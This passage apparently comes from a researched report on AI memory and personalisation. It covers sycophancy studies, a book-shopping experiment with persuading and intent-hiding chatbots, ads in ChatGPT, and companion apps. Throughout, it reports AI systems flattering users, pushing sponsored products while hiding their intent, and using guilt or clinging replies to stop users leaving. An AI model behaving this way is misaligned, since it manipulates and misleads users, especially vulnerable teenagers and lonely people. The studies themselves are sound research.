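Memory could also affect people by increasing a model's sycophancy, its tendency to agree with or flatter users when it shouldn't. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, tested this with real conversations. For two weeks, 38 students asked a chatbot their everyday questions, an average of 90 each. The researchers then gave five models ten stories of personal conflicts, adapted from an online forum whose members had judged the narrator to be in the wrong. Each story ended by asking whether the narrator had been wrong. The researchers counted a reply as sycophantic only if it did not hint that the narrator was at fault.

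The models answered with no information about the user, with a student's full conversations, or with a memory profile summarizing those conversations. The table shows the share of sycophantic replies with no information, then the estimated change in percentage points.

| Model | No information | With full conversations | With a memory profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
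| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |

Better-fitting advice is unlikely to explain the large increases for the first three models. The researchers had rewritten the stories so that any student might plausibly have told them, and a record of someone's questions about statistics homework has little to do with whether they were rude to a friend. The memory profiles came with an instruction to personalise, while the full conversations did not, so Jain and colleagues suggest that the instruction may matter more than the information about the user. In the relationship-advice trial, too, instructions to personalise seemed to change how people responded on the first day, before the chatbot had anything to remember.

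Some models also became more sycophantic when the researchers filled the input with artificially generated chats unrelated to the user. Sycophancy rose by 15 points for Llama 4 Scout and by 9 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Part of the apparent effect of knowing the user may therefore come from the length of the input. All five models date from 2025, and the newest, GPT 5.1, showed no significant change with either kind of real user information, so these figures may not describe current assistants.

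More recent work suggests that how a system stores memories also matters. *Recalling Too Well (2026)* compared five models using three memory systems with models that read the earlier conversations directly. The memory systems made sycophancy worse, in that users' earlier statements pulled the models away from correct answers. Much of the increase came from extraction, the step that selects what to save. One remedy the paper proposes is to store the assistant's side of the conversation too. This makes sense if extraction tends to keep a user's mistaken claim and drop the assistant's correction, so the mistake later looks like an established fact about the user.

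*OP-Bench (2026)*, a set of tests for chatbots with memory, covers another failure, in which a model confirms a memory it does not have. Suppose Priya says, "As I told you, I've finished the beginners' course", when she has told the assistant no such thing. A sycophantic assistant might agree that she had, then recommend the intermediate course. Priya would wrongly think the advice was based on a record of her progress rather than only on what she had just said.

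None of these tests shows whether a profile has to describe the right person to have an effect. *From Preference Data to Personalization (2026)* proposes asking a model the same question with no profile, with a profile of the person asking, and with a profile of someone as different from them as possible. If both profiles make the model more agreeable, the cause is having a profile at all, and more accurate memories would not solve the problem.

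These tests measure how models behave, not how people respond. The best evidence that agreement affects people is the work by Cheng and colleagues, described earlier, on conflicts discussed with a sycophantic AI. People might follow an AI's advice more often when it takes their side, but partly because it would be recommending what they already wanted to do. Someone who asks whether to skip a family dinner, is told that this is perfectly reasonable and then stays home has followed the advice, but might have stayed home anyway.

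An agreeable assistant could therefore either win or lose sales for a company. If Priya says that she is tempted to renew, it may persuade her to pay $60. If she says that she has lost interest in Portuguese, it may tell her that stopping sounds wise, and the service will lose the sale. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that sycophancy might strengthen the effects of personalisation, but they did not measure how agreeable their chatbots were. A trial could separate influence from agreement by asking people before the conversation what they intend to do, then checking how many do something else.

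## Can a shopping chatbot change what people buy by telling them a product suits them?

A shopping chatbot can strongly influence which product people choose. In the best experiment so far, people were nearly three times as likely to choose a sponsored book when a chatbot promoted it as when a search engine put it at the top of the results. The chatbots often told people that the sponsored book matched their tastes, but they also used so many other sales techniques that it is hard to tell how much telling people this contributed.

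### Choosing a book

In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 Americans who regularly read eBooks to choose one from a catalogue of 5,495 Kindle titles. Participants expected to receive the book they chose. Some used a search engine, and others talked to a chatbot running on one of five models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

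Each time the chatbot searched the catalogue, it got back five books, and the software had randomly marked one of them as sponsored. The search engine marked two in every ten books as sponsored. Someone choosing at random would therefore pick a sponsored book 20% of the time. On average, the sponsored books were no better than the others and no better suited to the reader. About 400 people used each version.

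| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Kept the book instead of taking $1 | Change in keeping after the debriefing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search engine that put sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 33% | −1 point |
| Chatbot that only placed sponsored books first | 26.8% | 30% | −3 points |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 38% | −5 points |
| Persuading chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 39% | −5 points |
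| Persuading chatbot told to hide its intent | 40.7% | 38% | −5 points |

Switching from search to chat made little difference by itself, and the 4.4-point gap could easily be chance. Telling the model to persuade added another 34 points, and the five models did not differ significantly in how persuasive they were.

The labels and the warning together lowered the rate by 5.7 points, which was not statistically significant. The interval runs from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 4, so labels may help somewhat, but they clearly did not bring the rate close to the rate with search. This comparison is also slightly less reliable than the others, because the labelled version ran in February 2026 and the unlabelled one in January.

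Only 22% of people who used the persuading chatbot reported any bias, compared with 15% of those whose chatbot hid its intent. Most of those who noticed bias could identify the sponsored books. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people who saw the labels noticed that a book was sponsored but did not connect this with the chatbot's arguments for it.

### Giving up a dollar

After choosing a book, participants could keep it or take $1 instead. This choice is the study's closest measure of spending, because anyone who kept the book gave up a dollar for something that cost $7.40 on average. Only about a third kept the book. In a pilot, nearly everyone took the money when the researchers offered $2, which means many participants can't have wanted their book very much.

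Salvi and colleagues had predicted that chatbots would increase the share of people who kept the book, but they found no significant differences between the versions. The rates do lean in the predicted direction. Pooled together, the three persuading versions differ from the other two by about six percentage points, a gap that would be unlikely to arise by chance. But this comparison was chosen after seeing the results, and it mixes two studies run weeks apart, so it is only a reason to test the question again.

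Persuasion clearly changed whose books people kept. If people kept sponsored books as readily as other books, about 23 in every 100 users of the persuading chatbot kept a sponsored one, compared with 7 in every 100 users of the search engine. On the same assumption, about 15 in every 100 chatbot users kept any other book, compared with 26 in every 100 search engine users. An advertiser would gladly pay for this, although most of its gain would come from other publishers.

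The researchers then explained the experiment, revealed which books were sponsored, and let everyone choose again between the book and the dollar. The share who kept their book fell by about five percentage points among people who had used the persuading chatbots, but hardly changed among those who had used the search engine. The fall was a net loss of roughly one in eight of those who had first kept their book. Salvi and colleagues interpret it as reactance, or pushback against being influenced.

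They also see the people who stuck with their choice as evidence that the chatbot had really convinced them. This may be true, but these people lost very little by keeping the sponsored book, so they had little reason to change their minds. The catalogue came from readers' lists of the best books of the past two decades, and the sponsored book had matched their request about as well as the others. The result might be quite different if the sponsored product were worse or more expensive.

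### "This one is perfect for you"

The researchers identified eleven sales techniques in the conversations. One, which they call personalization, is explicitly linking a book to the user's stated preferences, reading history or tastes so that the book seems especially suited to them. A chatbot might say, "You told me you love mysteries set in small towns, so this one is perfect for you." This combines remembering with singling out, but the study did not test long-term memory. Each participant had one short session, so the chatbot only had to remember what the person had said a few minutes earlier.

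Three language models read every book description in the persuading chatbots' conversations, and a technique counted only if all three found it. When the chatbot only had to persuade, personalization was 65 percentage points more common in descriptions of sponsored books than of other books. The software had picked the sponsored books at random, so they can't have suited the readers that much better. If it had picked a different book, the chatbot would presumably have told the same person that that book was perfect for them.

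Personalization was also associated with more choices of sponsored books. The estimated chance of choosing a sponsored book was 11.8 percentage points higher when the chatbot linked every sponsored book and none of the others to the reader than when it linked all the books to the reader equally often, with an interval from about 4 to 20. Two ways of disparaging the other books had larger estimates. The last column of the table below multiplies each estimate by how unevenly the chatbots actually used the technique.

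| Technique | Difference in use between sponsored and other books | Estimate for the largest possible difference | Estimate at the average difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caveats and warnings about the other books | 55 points | 20.9 points | 11.5 points |
| Flat, minimal descriptions of the other books | 42 points | 18.9 points | 7.9 points |
| Linking the sponsored book to the reader | 65 points | 11.8 points | 7.7 points |

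Given how often the chatbots used each technique, linking a book to the reader therefore mattered about as much as describing the other books flatly, and less than warning people off them. Neither of the negative techniques requires any information about the customer.

However, the models chose when to use each technique, so these figures don't show what the techniques caused. If someone asks for Victorian ghost stories and the randomly drawn sponsored book happens to be an excellent one, the chatbot can easily link it to the request, but the reader would probably have chosen it anyway. Talkative people also give a chatbot more material to work with and may be more open to its suggestions. Either pattern could produce an association of 11.8 points even if telling people that a book suits them had no effect.

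When the model had to hide its intent, the gap in its use of personalization was 33 points instead of 65. By the same estimates, this smaller gap would account for roughly 4 of the 20 points by which the concealed version was less successful. To test this, researchers would have to forbid personalization for a random half of customers and leave the rest of the sales pitch unchanged.

### Fitting a message to a personality

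An advertiser can also fit a message to someone without telling them. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write messages that matched people's psychological profiles, for instance by appealing to an extravert's love of company. Across four studies with 1,788 people, matched messages were significantly more influential than non-personalised ones. The researchers also asked how much people would be willing to pay, which is closer to a purchase than a rating is but doesn't require anyone to spend money.

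Tailoring a message's content to someone is different from telling them a product suits them, but the usual explanation for how each might persuade is similar. *How topic content shapes LLM personality-tailored persuasion* (2026) explains that matching a message to a person's traits can make it seem more relevant and lead them to relate it to themselves.

Simchon, Edwards and Lewandowsky (2024), in *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting*, found something similar with real political advertisements from Facebook. They scored ten advertisements by how much each should appeal to people who are open to new experiences, and measured openness in two groups of 440 and 804 people. The mismatch between a person and an advertisement is the difference between their scores in standard deviations, so a person 1.0 above average and an advertisement 0.4 above average have a mismatch of 0.6.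 This mismatch helped to predict how persuasive people found an advertisement, even after the researchers allowed for the person's openness and the advertisement's score.

In actual conversations about politics, personalisation seems to add much less. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) found that it had only a small effect, and that how developers trained and instructed a model mattered more. The flood experiment described earlier fits this pattern, since the assistant that mentioned people's hobbies was less persuasive than the plain one.

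The results may differ partly because the studies measured different things. People can easily rate a message written in their own style as persuasive without changing their minds. Hackenburg and colleagues measured opinion change, which is harder to achieve.

The subject matter probably also plays a part. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025) points out that targeting relies on the disputed assumption that people respond differently to the same message. Suppose an advertiser has two messages and two equal groups of customers. If each message moves its own group by 6 points and the other group by 4, sending either one to everybody gains 5 points on average, and perfect targeting gains 6. If each message moves its own group by 10 points and the other group not at all, targeting doubles the gain from 5 to 10. Tastes in books and holidays may be more like the second case, while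 political arguments may be more like the first if a good argument about taxes works on most people.

A conversation may also make a prepared profile redundant. A printed advertisement is personalised only if someone has chosen it for the reader, but any competent chatbot responds to what people tell it. Even the "plain" chatbot in a conversation study is therefore somewhat personalised, which leaves less for a profile to add. If this is right, an assistant's long-term memory should influence shoppers most in the first few sentences, before they have explained what they want.

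### A chatbot with a familiar name

Hildebrand and Bergner (2019) report in *AI-Driven Sales Automation* that a chatbot sold more upgrades when its name was similar to the customer's. They personalised their chatbots by matching the customer's gender, using a similar-sounding first name or copying the customer's type of language. In one car rental experiment, 29% of people chose a more expensive option on a website, compared with 49% using an ordinary chatbot and 55% using a personalised one.

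Most of the increase, 20 points, came from using an ordinary chatbot instead of the website. Only the remaining 6 points could be due to personalisation. The article does not give the group sizes, but the 20-point gap would be statistically significant with about 45 people in each group, while the 6-point gap would need around 530 per group. The article reports that a similar name increased upselling compared with a website, but this comparison does not show whether it worked better than a chatbot with an unrelated name.

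Giving a chatbot a name similar to the customer's is not really recognition, because it doesn't show customers that the chatbot knows who they are. The same is true of the surnames that donors shared with teachers.

The researchers' other work mostly concerns conversational style. Bergner, Hildebrand and Häubl (2019), in *Machine Talk*, describe four experiments in which people were more inclined to choose higher-priced offers when they shopped with a chatbot. In a 2023 journal article, also called *Machine Talk*, they report that three features of human dialogue made chatbots seem more human: taking turns, starting the next turn, and restating what the other person has just said. People were then more willing to accept recommendations and pay a higher price. Restating a customer's words is a slight form of remembering, similar to how waiters repeated orders and got larger tips. But it is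 only one of the three features, and the benefits were smaller when the task required less mutual understanding.

The car rental result seems to conflict with the book experiment, in which a chatbot that described the books neutrally did no better than a search engine. This may be because the car rental chatbot asked each customer about an upgrade, so they had to say yes or no, whereas people can ignore a box on a website. The book chatbot that only placed sponsored titles first didn't press anyone for an answer. Another possible reason is that chatbots were more of a novelty in 2019.

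Hildebrand and Bergner also had a conversational financial adviser recommend investments that were objectively wrong for people who knew something about investing. Despite warnings, people were three times as likely to accept the recommendation from the conversational adviser as from a website. A friendly conversation might sell bad products as well as good ones, even if the chatbot doesn't recognise the customer.

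### Shopping agents that read old reviews

A shop can tell customers much more convincingly that a product suits them if it has years of their reviews. *Personalization Matters* (Gao, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a shopping agent that does this with Amazon reviews. For each question, the agent retrieves up to five products, up to five of the customer's own past reviews and the most relevant earlier part of the conversation. Separate components then rank the products, explain how they match the customer's long-term preferences, and turn the explanation into a reply. For example, the agent might recommend a looser jacket to a customer who once complained that one was too tight, and give a reason based on that complaint.

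The researchers tested five versions of the system in 327 simulated conversations each and had GPT-4o score them. The full system averaged 4.82 out of 5, and removing only the past reviews lowered the score to 4.76. A version that could not look up anything, including the products and the earlier conversation, scored 3.74. In one conversation, it told a customer who had spent five turns describing a medium-firm mattress that no previous history was available. Most of the full system's advantage over this version therefore came from access to the catalogue and the conversation, rather than from the past reviews.

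Five real people also tried the system and rated the full version 4.60 on average and the version without retrieval 2.20. None of them bought anything. The experiment shows that such an agent can give more consistent recommendations, but it doesn't test whether mentioning a review helps sell the product, because the simulated customers couldn't have felt recognised.

Reading real conversations wouldn't settle this either, because people rarely tell a chatbot what they bought. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations*, examined 67 conversations in which people were looking for something to buy, mostly hotels. The assistant offered options or named places to buy in 52 of them, but only 18 contained any further message from the user about the purchase, and none of those messages reported a purchase or a decision to buy. Some people may still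 have bought something, but the records don't show what they did outside the chat.

Tannenbaum cites a July 2026 survey in which 57.5% of American adults who use AI at least occasionally had bought something on a chatbot's recommendation. That share could be high even if few shopping conversations lead to a purchase. If each conversation had a 5% chance of leading to one, someone who had 17 conversations would have about a 58% chance of buying at least once. Some of the buyers in the survey would also have bought the same product without the chatbot.

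### Advertising in chat assistants

OpenAI started testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States in February 2026. By late October, ads were available in 89 countries and over 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. Adults on the free plan and the cheap Go plan see the ads.

According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, ads appear below a reply with a clear label and run on separate systems from the chat model, and advertisers can't change what ChatGPT says. If so, ChatGPT is more like the version in the book experiment that only placed sponsored books first, which had little effect, than the chatbots that tried to persuade people. An ad may still benefit from appearing just below an answer that the user trusts.

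According to the help page, ChatGPT may use memories and recent chats to choose an advertisement if the user has turned on both personalised advertisements and memory. A separate switch stops it from using past chats and memory this way. Clicking on an advertisement does not add anything to memory, and advertisers never see a user's chats or memories. Personalised advertisements were not initially available in the European Economic Area or Switzerland.

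Pogorelec (2026), in *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about*, gives a somewhat different account from the end of August, in which advertisements depend on the current topic, rough location and type of device until the user accepts an offer of more personal ones. The two accounts may well describe different countries or different stages of the launch.

Using ChatGPT's memory of a user to choose an advertisement is content tailoring, and the user may not notice it. Suppose Priya asks about flights to Lisbon and sees an advertisement for a Portuguese course. The advertisement could be based on her question about flights or on her having once mentioned her sister's wedding. She could find out by selecting "About this ad". If she doesn't, she may buy the course without feeling recognised, or she may suspect that ChatGPT used the wedding when it used only the flights.

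In *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You Based On Your Prompts*, the journalist Cox (2026) reported in October that advertisers can also target individual ChatGPT users by email address, phone number or a phone's unique identifier. OpenAI has promised not to give advertisers anyone's email address. It could keep that promise if advertisers supply addresses they already have and OpenAI looks for matches, as is common in online advertising. The practice is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's February announcement, *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), in which the company promised safeguards against narrow targeting.

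In September, OpenAI used *Reimagining advertising with AI* to introduce a test of Sponsored Agents, a newer format that is closer to the book experiment. People who click on an advertisement can talk to an agent sponsored by the business. They know that the agent works for the seller, much as participants in the labelled version of the experiment knew that the chatbot would promote some of the books. More than half of those participants still chose a sponsored book. The comparison isn't exact, because people who click on an advertisement are already interested, but it suggests that knowing who pays for an agent may not protect people much from its arguments.

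According to OpenAI's help page, when users message an advertiser through an advertisement, the advertiser sees only the messages they send it. If this also applies to Sponsored Agents, the agent could use what a customer has just told it but not what they told ChatGPT in earlier conversations. A business might still recognise a returning customer from its own records.

Other companies also use conversations to choose advertisements. The American privacy group EPIC (2025) complained that Meta launched AI features in its apps in September 2023 but did not disclose until October 2025 that it would use people's chats with them to target advertising. Users may therefore have told Meta's assistant a lot before they knew that their chats could affect which ads they saw.

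OpenAI reported in March that its early tests of advertisements had not reduced users' trust and that few people dismissed the ads. But these results are about advertising in general and do not compare purchases with and without memory.

### The missing experiment

No experiment described so far has offered people the same product at the same price, varied only whether an AI recognised them, and measured what they spent. The book experiment had realistic products and a small cost, but the chatbots chose their own techniques. The memory trials varied recognition but did not involve any purchases.

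Suppose an outdoor shop has a chatbot that remembers its customers. For each customer, the software first picks the boots that best fit their needs, and then randomly chooses how the chatbot will recommend those boots.

| Version | What the assistant says |
|---|---|
| Plain | These boots have a wide toe and cost $120. |
| General reason | Many people get sore toes on long walks. These boots have a wide toe and cost $120. |
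| Naming | Maria, these boots have a wide toe and cost $120. |
| Remembering | You told me in March that you get sore toes on long walks. These boots have a wide toe and cost $120. |
| Singling out | I picked these boots for you in particular. They have a wide toe and cost $120. |

Maria would be shown the same boots in every version, so better-fitting advice could not explain a difference in what she buys. As with Priya's wedding, the version that uses remembered details should be compared with the one that gives a general reason, not with the plain message. The sentence that singles Maria out would be true this time, because the software did choose the boots for her.

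The shop should count the boots that customers buy and keep, and track what each customer spends over the next few months. If Maria buys in May the boots she would have bought in July, recognition has changed when she buys but not how much she spends overall. A customer who feels watched may also buy the boots and never shop there again.

If 5% of customers buy with the plain version, the shop would need to test each version on about 8,200 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 6%, and on over 31,000 to detect a rise to 5.5%. Most university studies are far smaller, but a large retailer or an assistant with more than a billion weekly users could easily reach those numbers.

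Researchers with smaller budgets could measure the price people are willing to pay. They would give each participant $20 and have the assistant recommend a product. The participant would write down the most they would pay for it, and a computer would then draw a random price. If that price was no higher than the participant's figure, they would buy the product at the random price; otherwise they would keep the money. People do best by answering honestly, because writing too much could make them overpay and writing too little could make them miss a price they would have accepted. If answers typically vary by about $5 and being remembered by the assistant adds 50 cents, the standardized effect size (d) is 0.1, and nearly 1,600 people per group would be enough. However, people may spend money a researcher has just given them more freely than their own.

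The shop could also randomly vary how well the recommended boots suit the customer. In each version, the assistant would recommend a decent but less suitable pair to half the customers, much as the experiment by Salvi and colleagues chose sponsored books at random. If being remembered increased sales only of the more suitable boots, it would probably be helping people notice good advice. If it increased sales of both equally, it would be leading people to buy boots whether or not the boots suited them.

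OpenAI could run the simplest version of this experiment with the advertisements it already shows. Among users who let memory shape their advertisements, it could choose each person's advertisement as usual, then add a line such as "Shown because you mentioned learning Portuguese" for a random half of them. Products and prices would be set the same way for both groups, so any difference in purchases would come from telling people that ChatGPT had remembered something about them.

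## How do companion apps turn recognition into payment and longer use?

Companion apps mostly sell recognition itself, whereas shops use it to sell other products. The app's character knows the user's name, asks how the exam went and claims to have missed them, and some apps charge for parts of this. Experiments show that a chatbot can keep people talking after they have said goodbye, but the most effective line did not depend on knowing the user. None of the research below measures whether being recognised makes people spend more on a companion.

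### What users pay for

Companion apps earn money from subscriptions, advertisements and small in-app purchases. *Playing Games with My Heart* (Rauh, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report that counted 337 active apps in July 2025, up from 16 in 2022, and projected their total 2025 revenue at $120 million. That would average about $356,000 per app, though a few popular ones probably earned most of the money.

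These figures leave out people who use a general assistant as a companion. In *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) studied 16 young adults who had been in a romance with an AI. Six of them had chosen ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, DeepSeek or Grok.

Replika seems to offer basic recognition for free and reserve other kinds for paying users. According to Replika's *Profile Information*, the character will remember a user's name and gender, and usually their favourite books and music and the friends and family they mention. A subscription called Replika Pro lets users make the character a romantic partner and unblurs some messages and photos. Free users can presumably see that the character has sent something personal but not what it is, much as free users of Match.com had to subscribe to find out who had written to them.

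A more advanced plan, Replika Ultra, lets users save memories and see which ones the character draws on in a conversation, and includes daily reflections on their chats. A separate help page on adding memories by hand doesn't mention a subscription, so free users may be able to do some of this. The listing for Luka's *Replika* in Apple's Canadian store prices Ultra at $114.99 a year, two monthly plans at $10.49 and $18.99, and packs of "gems", the app's currency, at $0.99 to $19.99. Replika sells Ultra only by the year, so someone who loses interest after three months has paid about $38 for each month of use.

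The character can also message the user first. Replika's App Store description promises that it will check in when it matters, "not just when you open the app". Nomi, a competing app, has a similar feature that users can switch on, according to eSafety, Australia's online safety regulator. A message asking how an exam went shows that the character remembers, and it gives the user a reason to open the app.

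Replika's characters keep a diary of what they supposedly did and thought while the user was away. Rauh and colleagues found that some entries seemed to encourage users to talk about particular topics and reveal more about themselves. Hwb, the Welsh government's education site, describes "quests" that reward users for tasks such as reading the diary. According to Replika's *Is the chat history infinite*, users can see only the past four months of chat. Diary entries and memories last longer, so users who haven't copied their older conversations are left with only the app's version of them.

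Companions may also remember different things from ordinary assistants. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) examines the code of twelve open-source projects. One, Psycheros, prompts its model to select memories for emotional tone and importance to the relationship. Another, Miru, gives priority to emotional triggers and habits. Leon, by contrast, saves facts, preferences and commitments. A companion that favors emotional memories might remember what made someone cry but forget which camera they own. Paid apps may work differently.

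### An audit of five apps

Rauh and colleagues chose five apps from a list of over 130, taking those with the most users among the apps that simulate relationships and let people customise a character: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. One researcher followed a script for each app, first creating an account and a character, then trying the free features. In the last round, the researcher bought some of the app's currency and a subscription, used the paid features and went through the steps to cancel. The team also left each app unused for 4 hours and for 25 hours and recorded the notifications that arrived.

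For the second and third rounds, two people independently looked for dark patterns, which are designs that steer users towards the company's benefit at their own expense. The audit found 276 across the five apps:

- 87 involved missing, unclear or misleading information.
- 100 involved skewed choices, such as a large "subscribe" button next to a tiny X.
- 89 fitted neither description, including some pop-up advertisements and rewards.

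Replika had 50 dark patterns of the first two kinds, compared with 31 to 37 for each of the other apps. These counts are a poor way to rank the apps by harm, because an app with more features has more places for a dark pattern, and a tiny close button counts as much as a misleading promise about a subscription. The last group is the least certain, because the annotators disagreed about 12% of it, twice the average rate, often over whether a common sales technique was bad enough to count.

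All five apps have their own currency, which obscures how much real money people spend and can leave them with a small balance that they can only use by coming back. All five also told users that a feature cost money only after they had taken steps to use it. Paradot, for example, announced that it was creating memories, but when the researcher tried to look at them, an offer to upgrade appeared first.

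Other designs link payment to the companion character. Replika shows the user's companion in the background of its subscription screens, and the companion expresses pleasure when the user buys something for it. Linky, Paradot and Replika score the "relationship" in levels, and higher levels can unlock features such as more "intimacy". Linky also gives its daily reward on the subscription screen, so anyone who collects it is likely to see the offers every day.

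The audit shows what a new user encountered in November 2025, not how people respond. A researcher following a script for a few days can't become attached to a character, and nobody measured how many users bought an upgrade after seeing one of these screens. Some payments may have little to do with the relationship. In Google Play reviews that the team analysed, people complained that they had paid but not received the promised features, or that they could not find out the price or cancel. Clearer information would prevent some of those purchases even if the character remained as affectionate.

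### "Before you go"

At the end of the audit, the researcher told each character that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's character replied that it valued their friendship and "would miss you deeply". Replika's character asked why they wanted to cancel.

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, tested such replies on a much larger scale. They had GPT-4o pose as a user, exchange four pairs of messages with a companion and then say goodbye, 200 times on each of six apps. On five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used emotional manipulation, such as guilt, hints that the user would miss something, or refusals to let them go. The share ranged from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, focuses on wellbeing and produced no such replies, so the share across all 1,200 farewells is about 31%.

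Each conversation used a new account, a different character or a fresh chat, so the characters had almost nothing to remember. Their replies about abandonment went to people they had just met.

Many people close the app without saying goodbye, which gives the chatbot no chance to respond like this. In three collections of real conversations, 12% to 23% of conversations contained a farewell. The share rose with the number of messages and passed half in some of the longest conversations, so the heaviest users are probably the most likely to get a manipulative reply.

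De Freitas and colleagues then ran experiments with more than 3,300 American adults. In one, 1,161 people chatted for 15 minutes with a companion called Jessie and sent a goodbye. Jessie replied in one of six ways, and participants could leave or keep talking for up to ten more minutes. In another, 1,137 different people imagined using a companion app, read one of these replies and rated how likely they would be to stop using it. The table combines the results of these two experiments.

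| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time | Extra messages | Intention to stop using the app, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm and refuses to let them leave | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Complains about not getting an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
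| "I exist solely for you" | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

The paper's headline figure, an increase in engagement of up to 14 times, is for the number of messages. Time spent increased about sixfold, to just over a minute and a half. Some of this increase came from the wording, since people had to reply to find out what the "one more thing" was.

Only "I exist solely for you" resembles singling out, because it tells users they are the character's whole reason for existing. It produced the smallest gain of the five replies and raised people's intention to stop using the app by 24 points. The most successful reply worked through curiosity and required no knowledge of the user. It did not make people more inclined to leave the app, so it is the most attractive choice for a company and probably the hardest for users to notice.

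Curiosity and anger statistically accounted for part of the extra engagement, but enjoyment and guilt did not. The researchers also read 250 conversations in which participants had answered a manipulative goodbye. In about three quarters, the participant repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they were polite about it. One person whom Jessie had grabbed by the arm offered to come back after eight in the evening. This politeness looks like the social habit, described earlier, of applying human manners to machines.

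The harm to the company is less certain than the extra minutes of use. When the character claimed to need the user or grabbed the user's arm, participants were also more likely to say they would warn others about the app and to think its maker deserved to be sued. But they had read only a single exchange in an imaginary app. A real user who has grown fond of a character might forgive such a message or find it touching.

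A third experiment tested whether the length of the conversation matters by having 1,160 participants chat for either 5 or 15 minutes before saying goodbye. The "one more thing" reply worked equally well in both cases. This is weak evidence about shared history, because 15 minutes is too short to build much of it and the appeal to curiosity depends on it less than the other appeals do. De Freitas and colleagues acknowledge that guilt might work better after a much longer or more intimate relationship. Testing that would require trying "I exist solely for you" on people who had talked to the same character for months.

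All these experiments measured engagement and intentions, not spending. The value of an extra minute depends on how the app makes money. HiWaifu plays a full-screen video advertisement whenever a user opens a chat, so it has more to gain from frequent visits than from long ones. Under a flat subscription, an extra minute brings in no revenue, and the company has to pay to generate the replies. Longer conversations could still increase revenue by making people less likely to cancel, but judging by the ratings, some of these replies would make them more likely to.

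### How a shared past holds people

Most of the evidence about longer relationships comes from users' own accounts. Chen and Hiniker interviewed each participant for about an hour, and 13 also shared parts of their chats. One woman felt her companion genuinely cared when it brought up a small detail she had mentioned days earlier. Another had a companion that remembered her birthday and their anniversary and prepared small surprises. A third found the character more endearing as it learned about her, until it seemed "more than a tool".

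Claims of need affected people differently, by giving them a problem to fix. When one student told his companion that he was tired of studying, it asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved, and he immediately asked what was worrying it. Another participant had to swear repeatedly that she loved her companion. Such claims can also drive people away. One character threatened suicide when its user wanted to break up, which left her too frightened to try another AI relationship.

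One participant's emotional work led directly to a payment. Her app allowed a limited number of free messages a day, and arguments with her AI boyfriend used them up quickly. When he blocked her, she would try to win him back and then have to pay for more messages. Her account does not show that the company designed the quarrels to sell messages. But only someone who already cared about the relationship would pay to repair it, so attachment is valuable to the company whether or not the character remembers anything.

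A larger study found similar experiences among people who were probably teenagers. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026) analysed 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts, which they paraphrased to protect the writers. One person felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot. Another had become attached and kept renewing a paid plan because losing access felt unbearable. A third wanted to see how a new companion would develop, so was considering spending money they did not really have.

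Shared history also makes it harder to switch to another app. Users in the study kept reminding forgetful characters of things they had done together, and some copied old conversations into new accounts. One thought that they could recreate their character on another service but that it would not feel like the same companion. Priya could switch to a cheaper Portuguese course because any competent one would teach her the language, but to switch companion apps she would have to give up a relationship. Memory can therefore keep someone paying even if the character never mentions a remembered detail when the subscription is due for renewal.

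Replika tells users that its memory makes the character more personalised "the longer you engage with it", and advises them to delete memories only when necessary. The advice is technically sensible, since a character with fewer memories knows less. But as memories build up, a long-standing customer who cancels would lose a more personalised character than a new customer gets.

None of these accounts shows how common such experiences are. Chen and Hiniker recruited partly by contacting people who had posted about their AI relationships, and Namvarpour and colleagues searched for posts with words linked to attachment and overuse. They then used a language model to identify posts by teenagers. Most of the posts it flagged were by teenagers, but it missed about a quarter of the teenagers' posts.

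### Youth and loneliness

Rauh and colleagues cite a survey of 1,060 Americans aged 13 to 17 in which 72% had used an AI companion at least once and 52% used one regularly. The survey counted uses such as practising conversations, so most of these teenagers were not in anything like a romance with one.

Young users are probably more vulnerable. Chen and Hiniker point out that people aged 18 to 25 are often still exploring intimacy, so a character that declares its love within days may shape what they expect from a partner. Teenagers also have fewer alternatives for support. In the posts that Namvarpour and colleagues studied, parents could be unavailable, and professional help could require permission and an appointment, while the chatbot answered at once.

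Teenagers usually have less money than adults, so the main harm to them may be lost time. Some posts described giving up sleep, schoolwork and contact with friends, and one described a panic attack when the site was down. A company that measured only their payments would miss most of this harm.

Loneliness probably has a similar effect, because someone with few other people to talk to gains more from a companion and loses more by leaving. But neither study compared lonely users with others, or younger users with older ones, on the same app. The studies show that vulnerable people use these products and that some are harmed, but they don't measure how much youth or loneliness adds to the risk.

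### A week of conversation, then a request

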